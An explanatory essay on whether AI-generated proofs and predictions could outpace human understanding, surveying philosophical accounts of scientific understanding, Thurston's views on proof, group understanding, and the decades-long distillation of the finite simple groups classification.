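# Could AI-driven science outrun human comprehension, and would simpler theory restore understanding?

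## The question and the two arguments behind it

In discussions of what science is for, an oracle is an imagined device that answers every scientific question correctly but explains nothing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought science somewhat closer to this by producing correct proofs, predictions and designs that no one can yet explain. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of computer code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and looked forward to the work that would explain its new ideas. Could science outgrow human comprehension in this way? If it did, would rewriting the results as simpler theory that people can learn and teach restore understanding?

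In *The Theory of Everything*, the physicist David Deutsch (1996) imagines that a visitor from another planet has left on Earth a machine that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment. Engineers give it the design of a spaceship and the details of a test flight, and it predicts that the ship will explode on takeoff. The prediction could save a test pilot's life, but the engineers still don't know what to change. To work that out, they need to understand how the ship was supposed to fly, which the machine doesn't explain. They could submit more designs, but they would have to think of them first. Deutsch concludes that the machine would replace experiments, but people would still need theories. On this view, the physical world is already such an oracle, because it gives the true outcome of any experiment that someone performs but doesn't explain it.

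Deutsch's machine only predicts. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, begin with a more capable one, an oracle that gives anyone who asks a vaccine against a new virus or a proof of an old conjecture. This oracle could also provide plans for a spaceship that does not explode, so the point about the stranded engineers loses most of its force. But nobody could say why the vaccine works, or carry on if the oracle stopped working, and people would still have to decide which questions to ask it and what the answers meant for them.

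Some of these losses would be harmless in practice if an oracle were always right and always available, but real systems guarantee neither, so it is still useful to know where an answer would fail. Scientists also want to know why an answer is right. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine such an oracle in particle physics, chemistry and biology, and argue that scientists would not be satisfied until they understood how it made its predictions.

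### Verified and understood results

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish between verifying a result and understanding it. A result is verified once someone has checked it by methods the field accepts, such as independently repeating an experiment or checking a proof line by line. It is understood if members of the human research community can also explain, defend and contest it. Understanding here means grasping why a result holds well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and see where it would fail. Philosophers have finer accounts, but this one is enough to start with.

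The running totals of the odd numbers, starting from 1, are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, always squares. The identity n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)² verifies the pattern, since it shows that adding the next odd number to one square gives the next square. A student can check every symbol and still not see why the totals are squares. The reason is easier to see with n² pebbles laid out in a square, because adding a border along two adjacent sides takes 2n + 1 pebbles and makes the next square.

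A student who sees this can explain the pattern and extend it to a new case. Covering three adjacent faces of a cube of side n to make the next larger cube takes 3n² + 3n + 1 blocks, so 1, 7, 19 and 37 should add up to a cube, and they do (64). The student can also explain why the pattern breaks if the sum starts from 3 instead of 1. The first pebble is missing, so every total falls one short of a square. The picture doesn't make the theorem any more certain than the algebra did.

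Mathematicians long had little need for this distinction. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, the mathematician Alexander Gamburd (2026) observes that whoever produced a deep theorem had understood it, so publishing the theorem announced the result, identified its contributors and demonstrated understanding all at once.

### Proof checkers and trained models

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, in which a computer checks every step of a proof. For instance, the line `example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by decide` states that one plus one is two and calls a routine, `decide`, to prove it. Lecture notes from MIT explain that such routines, and any AI that writes Lean code, search for a proof, and then a small core program called the kernel checks what they found. Users need to trust only the kernel, however strange the search was.

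Passing Lean's check means precisely that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved. The check doesn't establish whether the statement is the one people had in mind. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down a complicated formula, name it after a famous conjecture and prove it without proving anything about the conjecture.

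The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter routine for proofs from untrusted sources, including unreviewed AI output. Someone first writes the intended statement in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submission proves exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes several independently written proof-checking kernels. This still assumes, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound, that no bug affects all the kernels at once and that the trusted file contains no mistakes. None of these checks tests whether a proof explains why the theorem holds, so Lean accepts an illuminating argument and a proof that works through a million separate cases by the same standard.

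A trained model is hard to read for a different reason. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. AlphaFold, for example, takes the sequence of units in a protein and predicts the protein's shape. Before training, the parameters are arbitrary and the predictions are useless. During training, a program compares predictions with known structures, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this a great many times, and no one ever writes down the rules by which a sequence determines a shape.

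Anyone with access to the model can look up all of its parameters, but a single parameter means nothing to a biologist on its own. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, gives the example of chess engines. Even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain an engine's move, because it results from millions of parameters that do not correspond to the concepts of human chess.

A model can write a proof that people can read even if they can't read the model itself. An enormous proof is hard to follow because of the number and arrangement of its steps, but they are all in the text. A bare prediction has no steps, so anyone who wants reasons for it must look inside the model or go back to studying the proteins.

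### Distillation

Distillation means rewriting a difficult result as simpler theory that people can learn and teach. (Computer scientists also use the word for training a small model on the output of a large one.) In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes a very similar process, canonicalization, in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one, connect it to neighbouring results and absorb it into the standard toolkit. Tao places this stage last, after generating a proof, verifying it, communicating it and getting the community to digest it, and calls it the slowest.

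Distilling a formal proof takes more than translating it into English. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) argues that software can do the translation fairly easily, but that the English version still serves to certify the result, as the code did. An explanation has to take account of the surrounding mathematics and the people who will read it.

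A shorter description of the facts is not enough for understanding either. Deutsch compares an archive of recorded planetary positions with a formula that gives all of them. The formula is easier to remember and also covers future positions, but someone who has memorised it understands the motions no better than before. On Deutsch's account, general relativity does provide understanding because it explains the motions through the curvature of space and time, and this one fairly simple theory covers an unlimited number of facts that nobody could take in one by one.

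### The worry

AI may produce results too fast, or in forms too strange, for people to absorb. Speed alone could be enough for science to outrun comprehension, even while human understanding keeps growing. Suppose a field verifies 1,000 new results a year and its members come to understand 200 of them. After ten years, they understand 2,000 more results, but the backlog of verified results they don't yet understand has grown by 8,000.

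Tao calls it "proof indigestion" when proofs are verified faster than anyone can write them up readably, and published faster than the community can work them into definitive form. Libraries of formal mathematics maintained by AI agents also grow faster than anyone can read them. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) finds it unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

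A single result could also be too strange to understand, which is a separate problem. At the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao spoke of 100,000-line proofs that even the people who prompted the AI might not understand, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). Gamburd expects even harder proofs, with so many cases and such tangled connections that no one could understand them in a lifetime. The reason given is that training rewards proofs for passing the checker, not for being readable. Jeannot similarly fears that scientific theories might predict accurately while resting on intermediate ideas that no person chose, so that scientists could not argue about them, extend them or know when they fail.

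More readers or a pause in production would help with a backlog of ordinary results, but not with a proof too long to read in a lifetime.

### The simplification argument

The hopeful reply is that difficult results have become textbook material before, so AI's results will too, and any loss of understanding will be temporary. This argument has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false for a different reason.

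1. Hard results in the past were eventually simplified and taught. A substantial body of important results that specialists accepted long ago, and that nobody has managed to make teachable since, would refute this.
2. AI's results are like them in the relevant respects. This fails if earlier simplifications depended on something that AI's results lack, such as an author who already understood the main idea and could explain it.
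3. A simpler version exists and can be found. The counterexample would be a result whose every adequate account is beyond human grasp, or one whose simple account exists but lies out of reach of any feasible search.
4. It can be found fast enough to keep pace. A backlog that went on growing even with people and machines distilling as fast as they could would show this to be false.
5. Mastering the simpler version counts as understanding the result. Against this would stand people who had mastered the simpler version and still could not explain why the original result holds, apply it to new cases or see where it fails.

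Premises 3, 4 and 5 come close to establishing the conclusion by themselves. If simpler versions exist, are found in time and provide real understanding, it hardly matters whether the past went the same way. Premises 1 and 2 give a reason to believe the other three. Showing that AI's proofs are unlike anything in the history of mathematics would remove that reason, but the conclusion might still be true on other grounds, for instance because AI systems became good at writing the explanations themselves. If premise 3, 4 or 5 fails, that weakens the conclusion directly.

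Even those three are not enough, because they concern only what can happen, and the conclusion is about what will happen. Somebody has to do the distilling, and others have to want to learn the result. Tao urges mathematicians to give less weight to being first with a proof and more to digesting proofs, which would be unnecessary advice if distillation happened on its own.

Premise 3 is hard to test because a known proof sets only an upper limit on how hard a theorem is. Someone may find a simpler proof later, a point made in a March 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A million-line proof is therefore not evidence for or against the existence of a fifty-page one.

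The argument also depends on how many results its premises cover. If they cover every result, one theorem that can never be explained makes the argument fail. It is more reasonable to read them as covering most results, especially those that much other work depends on. A few unexplained theorems at the edge of a field would then do little harm to the argument, but even one at the foundation of a field could seriously weaken it.

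## What it takes to understand a result beyond knowing it is correct

The fifth premise of the simplification argument is that people who master a simpler version of a result understand the result. Whether that is true depends on what understanding requires, a question in which philosophers of science long showed little interest. Krenn and colleagues recall that Carl Hempel, who did much to clarify scientific explanation, considered understanding a psychological by-product of research that philosophy could ignore. More recent philosophers have given definite accounts of understanding, and three cases help to compare them.

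The first case is a pupil who has memorised a proof that √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Suppose √2 = a/b, where a/b is a fraction in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, and therefore a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms. The pupil can write this out perfectly and knows from the teacher that it is correct, but cannot see why any line follows from the one before.

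A forecaster might have a computer model that has never been wrong. It predicts tomorrow's weather from today's measurements, but nobody can explain how.

In the last case, a physicist explains Boyle's law, by which halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. The lecture notes *Thermodynamics of dilute gases* attribute the pressure to molecules hitting the walls. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed v and bounces straight back transfers momentum 2mv. In a box of side L it returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L on that wall. Adding the forces from N molecules and dividing by the wall's area L² gives P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V is the volume and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² in the direction of that wall. Temperature determines that average, so at a fixed temperature pressure times volume stays constant. The derivation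 treats molecules as points that exert no forces on each other, which is false of every real gas.

### Having an explanation and grasping it

In *No Understanding without Explanation*, Michael Strevens (2013) defends what he calls the simple view, that a person understands why something happens if and only if they "grasp a correct scientific explanation" of it. On this view, an explanation is a set of propositions with a certain structure, such as an argument that leads from laws of nature to the fact in question. To grasp it, a person has to grasp both that the propositions are true and that they fit together in the required way.

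Strevens argues that understanding takes more than knowledge. Suppose Newton's theory of gravity is correct, and someone knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows everything in the explanation and knows that the argument is valid. Strevens holds that they still don't understand Kepler's laws if they can't see how Newton's laws lead to them. The pupil with the memorised proof is in much the same position.

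The 2013 paper leaves the nature of grasping open and calls it perhaps the deepest question in philosophy. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) proposes an answer for properties, which is that people grasp a property to the extent that they can recognise instances of it. On this account, a pupil who knows the word "even" but cannot tell that 4c² is even for every integer c has little grasp of the property.

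Kareem Khalifa argues in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge* that understanding is knowledge of explanations and comes in degrees. A person has minimal understanding once they believe, roughly correctly, that one thing explains another. Their understanding improves as they learn more of the correct explanations and the connections between them, and as their beliefs come closer to scientific knowledge. For Khalifa, scientific knowledge involves comparing plausible rival explanations and keeping those the evidence favours.

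The two accounts disagree about the pupil. If the proof explains why √2 is irrational, and the pupil believes that it does, the pupil has a little understanding by Khalifa's standard and none by Strevens's. Strevens explicitly departs from Khalifa on this point. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Khalifa would still rank the pupil far below a classmate who can connect the proof to the way whole numbers break up into primes. For a community deciding whether it understands an AI's proof, the higher degrees of understanding matter much more than where understanding begins.

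### Being able to use a theory

Henk de Regt and Dieks (2003) argued in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* that understanding depends on the people who use a theory as well as on the theory itself. In de Regt's later version of the account, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

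The physicist passes this test easily. Heating a sealed container of gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. The physicist can see this without writing an equation, whereas the forecaster has to run the weather model to see any of its consequences. Krenn and colleagues similarly call AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, an oracle that does not directly provide understanding in de Regt and Dieks's sense, although people might come to understand more with its help.

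Earlier scientists had proposed narrower tests of understanding. Lord Kelvin wanted a mechanical model of anything he was to understand, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted to be able to visualise it. De Regt and Dieks treat mechanical models and visualisation as tools that help some scientists at some times. A result can therefore become intelligible either when someone rewrites the theory or when people acquire the skills to make sense of the existing one. The simplification argument covers only rewriting the theory.

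*Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's book of that name, points out that de Regt offers seeing consequences without calculation only as a sufficient condition for intelligibility, so a theory might be intelligible in some other way. The reviewer also worries that the account is too permissive. A just-so story can be easy to use, consistent and compatible with the known facts without giving anyone real understanding. De Regt even accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. These objections do little to help the forecaster, who fails the test anyway, but they suggest that a theory that is easy to use may still be a poor explanation.

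The philosopher Alison Hills describes this skill more concretely, as control over the relationship between a fact and the reason for it. Someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation and give one in their own words. They can also work out p from q, and do the same with a similar pair of claims they have not been shown. The pupil might follow the teacher's explanation but could not do the rest, and would have to memorise a separate proof for √3.

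Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding*, does not accept that such abilities make understanding different in kind from knowledge. Sullivan grants that understanding involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge of facts involves the same kind of cognitive ability, so understanding need not be a form of practical know-how like riding a bicycle. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, replies that we should judge whether someone knows a fact by how they came to believe it, but whether they understand it by what they have achieved. Since Sullivan agrees that understanding involves these abilities, a person who lacks them lacks understanding whichever side is right.

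### Explanations that are partly false

The physicist's model raises a different problem because it isn't true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* treats this as a question about whether understanding is "factive", meaning that it has to be connected to the truth as knowledge is.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding can rest on useful falsehoods. No gas is ideal, but the ideal gas model reveals a pattern that real gases approximately share by leaving out the size of molecules and the forces between them. Describing every attraction between every pair of molecules would be more accurate, but would probably make the pattern harder to see. Elgin holds that a body of ideas as a whole must answer to the facts, but that it can do so even if some of its parts are false, and that scientists need not treat those parts as defects to fix.

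Strevens, replying to Elgin, still requires a model to be correct, but applies that requirement to what the model conveys when scientists interpret it properly. He interprets setting the long-range forces between molecules to zero as a true claim that those forces make no difference to the fact that Boyle's law approximately holds, rather than a claim that there are no such forces. He reads biologists' models with infinite populations and economists' models with perfectly rational people the same way. These models are correct only where population size or irrationality makes no difference, which he says is often far from obvious in economics.

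De Regt relaxes the truth requirement further than Strevens does. In *Scientific understanding* (2015) he argues that the crucial condition for understanding is an intelligible theory, so idealised and even fictional models can provide it. Strevens's strongest counterexample is the young-earth creationist with a detailed, internally coherent story of how a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Creationists don't understand the canyon, though they may feel that they do, because the explanation is wrong. De Regt can reject the story because it conflicts with the evidence, and Elgin can reject it because its falsehoods hide how the canyon formed.

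All three philosophers therefore allow that the physicist understands Boyle's law, and all three can explain why the model stops helping in some conditions. If someone cools and compresses a real gas far enough, the attractions between molecules pull it together into a liquid, whereas an ideal gas never condenses. Strevens would say that the attractions now make a difference, and Elgin would say that the falsehood is no longer useful. The philosophers disagree about how to describe the physicist's success, but their agreement that it is a success matters more for distillation, since simpler theory nearly always leaves something out.

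The verdicts below come from applying the five accounts to the three cases. Strevens, de Regt and Khalifa wrote about empirical science, so their accounts have to be extended somewhat to cover a proof.

| Account | Pupil with a memorised proof | Forecaster with a perfect black box | Physicist with an idealised gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strevens | No, because the pupil doesn't see how the steps connect | No, because there is no explanation to grasp | Yes, because what the model omits makes no difference to the law |
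| De Regt | No, because the pupil can't use the ideas in the proof | No, because the forecaster sees no consequences without running the model | Yes, because the theory is intelligible and fits the evidence |
| Hills | No, because the pupil can't adapt the reasons | No, because the forecaster has no reasons to give | Yes, provided the reasons given are true ones, such as impacts on the walls |
| Khalifa | A little, if the proof is explanatory | No, because the forecaster knows no explanation | Yes, and more so with knowledge of how real gases depart from the model |
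| Elgin | No, because the pupil can't reason with the proof | No, because the forecaster has only outputs | Yes, and the falsehoods help |

The forecaster fails every time, but this could change if they spent years altering the model's inputs and noticed that a warmer sea brings heavier rain to one valley and hardly affects the next. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén holds that a person understands something to the extent that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, even if they have not learned an explanation. On that view, the forecaster would have gained some understanding. But this assumes that the forecasting model is also right about weather that never occurs. A model that is always right about the actual weather might not be, and then the forecaster's experiments would be worthless.

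### Learning by being told

If a reliable person says that a theorem is true, the listener can come to know it just by believing them. Understanding doesn't seem to spread as easily. Heidari and Mohseni state the usual view that people can acquire knowledge from testimony, but to understand something they must grasp it themselves.

Philosophers often illustrate the difference between knowing and understanding with Duncan Pritchard's example of a house that burned down because of faulty wiring. A parent who has worked out the cause tells a young child. The child can now say why the house burned down, but can't explain how wiring starts a fire, say whether a working fuse would have prevented it, or recognise the same danger in another house. Both know the cause, but only the parent understands it. Mathematicians are in a position like the child's if all they know about an AI-written proof is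 that it passed a computer check. They have excellent grounds for believing the theorem, but they cannot yet use the reasons for it.

The objection is that testimony sometimes does pass on understanding. An adult who hears that the wiring was faulty may understand at once. Simple explanations also don't seem to require a great achievement from the listener. Someone who learns that a cup broke because it fell on a stone floor has very little left to work out.

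Experience in mathematics supports the objection to some extent. In his 1993 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston describes explaining one of his theorems to a mixed audience. He could convey some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to understand them. With other parts it was the other way round. The difference lay in what the listeners already knew.

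So the usual view is too strong if it means that nobody can ever come to understand something by being told. The adult and the topologist can complete an explanation from a few words because they already have the rest of it. The child can't, however trustworthy the parent is. Trust in the source is enough for knowledge, but a listener who is to understand also needs the background, and distillation has to supply whatever part of it is missing. (Whether it's enough for someone else in the community to have the background is a separate question.)

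### Whether science progresses by knowledge or by understanding

The philosopher Alexander Bird would count it as progress when a field verifies results faster than people can understand them, because Bird holds that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. Dellsén disagrees and holds, as Heidari and Mohseni summarise the position, that science progresses when understanding grows, so that scientists can correctly explain or predict things they could not before.

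Bird's view fits cases in which evidence turns a lucky guess into an established fact. Science moves forward in these cases, even though nobody's picture of the world changes. Dellsén's main cases count against the view. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, by supposing that molecules were striking them. Dellsén argues that the evidence for molecules was still too disputed for his explanation to count as knowledge, yet it greatly increased understanding. Conversely, correlations that nobody can explain add to knowledge but do little for understanding.

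A defender of Bird can reply that Einstein's explanation became a clear advance once experiments confirmed it, and that unexplained correlations are often valuable. Doctors who find that a habit goes along with a disease have learned something before they know the mechanism. Neither example seems decisive, because most people will want to say that science gained something in both.

The field described earlier verifies 1,000 results a year and comes to understand 200. If verified results count as known, all 1,000 count as progress by Bird's measure. By Dellsén's measure, progress is closer to 200 results, plus whatever the other 800 add to people's ability to predict. Progress by Dellsén's measure therefore requires understanding to grow, while by Bird's a field can keep progressing even as its members understand a shrinking share of what they know.

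A more radical position is that understanding has no scientific value of its own. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises it against de Regt, who argues that science needs intelligible theories because it aims at correct explanations. An empiricist could answer that explanations matter only because they help make accurate predictions, and that any further comfort they give is psychological. On this view, the forecaster with the perfect model has everything meteorology could offer. But the argument works only for a model that is perfect and stays perfect. A real model might fail, and somebody has to notice when it does, which is much easier for a person who knows why the model normally works.

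### Thurston on the aim of mathematics

In mathematics the empiricist's answer is less appealing, because many theorems make no predictions that anyone wants. Thurston's essay is the best-known statement of the alternative. He writes that asking how mathematicians prove theorems is the wrong place to start, because it assumes that progress consists of proving them. He asks instead how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and denies that they are trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

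One of Thurston's examples is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thinks people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. He compares them to beginners who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want it.

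Understanding can take many forms. Thurston lists ways of thinking about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point and the view through a stronger and stronger microscope. He remembers learning each as something new and then having to reconcile it with the others. Translating them into precise formal definitions starts to erase the differences between them. If Thurston is right, a formal proof can be complete and still omit much of what a mathematician who understands the subject has in mind.

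Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years, people began leaving the field, and graduate students were advised not to enter it. Friends told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the subject. He didn't believe he had exhausted it, because many interesting questions remained open. He blamed his papers, which recorded conclusions without the background needed to follow them, and his assumption that other mathematicians mainly wanted answers, when they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and earn credit for their own theorems.

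When Thurston moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining how he thought. He sent out course notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were inspiring, but also that their seminars had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. This is one mathematician's recollection, and we can't use it to separate the effect of unreadable papers from the effect of a rival who seemed likely to prove everything first. Even so, it is a case of correct and important results making a field less active without any machine being involved.

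Thurston was also defending himself. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers who quote his essay often forget that it answered an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had cited his work as a grand insight whose proof was never fully published. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called Thurston a mathematician of extraordinary power and warned that he should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Informal understanding that satisfied him might not be enough for other people.

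They had a point, and Thurston's own example strengthens it. He mentions that experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because they followed its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The first version turned out to have a serious gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed in 1994. This doesn't refute Thurston, who had expressly said that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof. But it shows that people can have a well-founded understanding of an argument's ideas even when the argument contains an error, so understanding and verification have to be judged separately.

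Thurston expected computers to help mathematicians compile formally correct proofs and considered this worthwhile, but he thought proofs that people can understand and check mattered most. In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Andrew Ng (2026) argues that Thurston's essay still holds lessons for mathematicians three decades later. Ng, a doctoral student in Bonn, opposes the use of generative LLMs on environmental and ethical grounds. If a mathematician's real function is to produce human understanding, as Ng believes, a machine that produces proofs does not by itself take over the job.

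### A working standard

These accounts disagree about what understanding is, but they largely agree on how to recognise it. This agreement is useful because nobody can observe grasping directly. Khalifa, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, note that each theory of understanding has implications for how a person who understands should reason, and that researchers can compare those implications with studies of how people do reason.

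Asking what would happen if circumstances changed is an especially useful way to test understanding. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski describes understanding as knowledge of what depends on what, which lets a person infer what would have happened if things had been different. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) uses the same idea to test understanding of technology, asking what would happen if someone changed a device's design. The test draws on an earlier benchmark for scientific understanding by Barman and colleagues.

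Such tests must use questions that are new to the person answering them, since a diligent pupil could memorise the answers to familiar ones. The person must also answer without running the system that produced the result. Otherwise the forecaster could pass by typing the question into the weather model. Krenn and colleagues apply a similar rule to an imagined material that revolutionises batteries: discovering it would count as understanding only if chemists could use the underlying principles elsewhere without computation. Feeling that one has understood is not evidence either way, as the creationist's confidence about the Grand Canyon shows.

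Someone who understands a result has all four of the following abilities, though possibly to different degrees.

1. They can explain why the result holds. Words are not essential. Strevens discusses a person who has learned from an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, and who can only show this with the model. Strevens counts that as understanding.
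2. They can transfer the reasoning to new cases. A pupil who understood the proof about √2 could prove that √3 is irrational by replacing "even" with "divisible by 3".
3. They can answer what-if questions. If the molecules of a gas were heavier but the temperature stayed the same, they would hit the walls less often and transfer more momentum each time. These effects cancel, so the pressure would not change.
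4. They can detect where the reasoning fails. The proof about √2 does not work for √4, because 4 divides 6² without dividing 6. The same step fails for √8, since 8 divides 4² without dividing 4, but √8 is irrational all the same. A pupil who understood the proof would know that it had broken down in both cases and that only in the first was the conclusion false.

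## Who has to understand: a person, a community or a machine

An examiner could test one pupil for these four abilities in an afternoon. It is less clear whom to examine about a large scientific result, because often no single scientist could answer for all of it. In 1983, 99 physicists submitted a paper on short-lived charmed particles. The team had spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps 50 more collecting data, then sifted 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), who describes the experiment in *Epistemic Dependence*, reports that many of the authors would not even know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had made that necessary, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

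Hardwig illustrates such cases with five people, A to E. A knows one fact and B knows another. C relies on A's fact and draws a conclusion from it. D combines C's conclusion with B's fact to derive a result, p, and E takes D's word for p. None of them has all the evidence. Hardwig thinks we must still say that p is known, because otherwise much of modern science would not count as knowledge. If so, either D and E know p vicariously, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or only the five of them together know it.

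In both cases the chain has to end with people who have the evidence, because people can't establish a fact just by citing one another. Depending on others is therefore not a loss of understanding in itself. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on. But Heidari and Mohseni observe that when individuals stop doing a task, the understanding usually passes to specialists, toolmakers or teachers, whom others can question.

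### Whether a group can understand

*Group Understanding* (Kenneth Boyd, 2021) makes a case about understanding similar to the one Hardwig made about knowledge. Boyd objects to the simplest proposal, that a group understands something if most of its members do. In Boyd's example, one historian blames the fall of Rome on barbarian invasions and another blames corruption. Either cause would have been enough, so both historians understand the event to some degree. But each rejects the other's explanation, so as a pair they can't give a consistent account.

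Boyd prefers to say that a group can grasp an explanation that no member grasps alone. The reasons have to be somewhere in the group, and its members have to rely on one another, aware that they share a goal they couldn't reach alone. Boyd compares two garages with equally skilled specialists and a car that makes an odd noise because of a combination of brake and alignment faults. In one garage, the mechanics trust each other and talk, so together they can tell the owner what caused the noise. In the other, they distrust each other and work separately. They also stop the noise, but nobody can say why it occurred.

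The reliance has to be mutual. If one person on the riverbank is a bodybuilder who needs no help, and the others merely touch the rope, Boyd would say that only the bodybuilder is gripping it.

In the better garage, one mechanic understands the brakes and another understands the alignment. Heidari and Mohseni, drawing on Boyd, warn that a group's understanding is empty if no member needs to grasp anything. Mechanics who all followed instructions from a diagnostic computer might cooperate perfectly and fix the noise, but they would have no partial explanations to put together. Heidari and Mohseni therefore require that the human members together hold the understanding, and that the community as a whole can check and contest the result.

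Malfatti (2022), in *Understanding phenomena*, argues that a group can understand something even if none of its members does. The main example is a group of science teachers who privately deny that people cause climate change. They learn the theory for a school event and endorse it as a group because the scientific community supports it. Malfatti concludes that the group understands climate change but the individual teachers don't, because they don't personally endorse the theory. But Malfatti acknowledges in a note that every teacher can explain the theory and draw consequences from it. The endorsement is therefore the only thing the group has that its members lack. Mathematicians with an unreadable AI proof, by contrast, willingly endorse the theorem but can't explain it.

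Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, see no need to treat whole scientific communities as things that understand. When someone says that the neuroscientific community understands how hunger affects aggression, they take this as a loose way of saying that at least one neuroscientist understands it, partly thanks to the community, and has communicated it in the way the field expects. On this reading, the astronomical community understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory, although most astronomers rejected it.

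### The classification of finite simple groups

These views are easiest to compare on a proof that is too long for one person. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Performing any two in turn gives another in the collection, and each has an inverse that undoes it. Many finite groups break down into smaller ones. The six rotations of a regular hexagon break down into a group of two and a group of three, whereas the five rotations of a regular pentagon do not. Mathematicians call a group of more than one transformation simple if it does not break down. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad types or is one of 26 exceptions.

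The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, dates most of the theorems to 1955–1983 and recalls that Daniel Gorenstein, a leader of the effort, called it the "Thirty Years War". The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says that no one had been able to read the whole proof from beginning to end.

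When mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, no one had published a full argument for a family called the quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled this gap with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages, which MacTutor's *Michael Aschbacher's Books* dates to 2004. In Hardwig's terms, anyone who relied on the theorem before then was relying on a chain that did not end in evidence, and good cooperation could not make up for this. On Boyd's account, too, the community has to have the reasons, and it did not yet have all of them for the quasithin groups.

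Gorenstein and Richard Lyons had already begun rewriting the proof in 1981. Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023), a summary of a talk by Solomon, describes the aim as a detailed proof that rests on a small and explicit set of background results and fills twelve volumes. Mathematicians expect this second-generation proof to take about 5,000 pages, roughly a third of the original length. Gorenstein died in 1992, and Lyons and Solomon carried on with younger colleagues. *Update on GLS* (Lyons and Solomon, 2019) listed eight published volumes, and ten had appeared by the end of 2023. Distilling the proof has taken the people best qualified to do it more than four decades.

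The delay is more serious because the specialists are aging. A mathematician who finished a doctorate in 1975 at the age of 26 turned 77 in 2026. After the specialists die, readers who get stuck on their articles can't ask them for help. If Boyd is right that group understanding depends on members relying on one another, it can fade as specialists retire and die, even if every page survives. The younger collaborators matter for preserving that understanding as well as for finishing the volumes.

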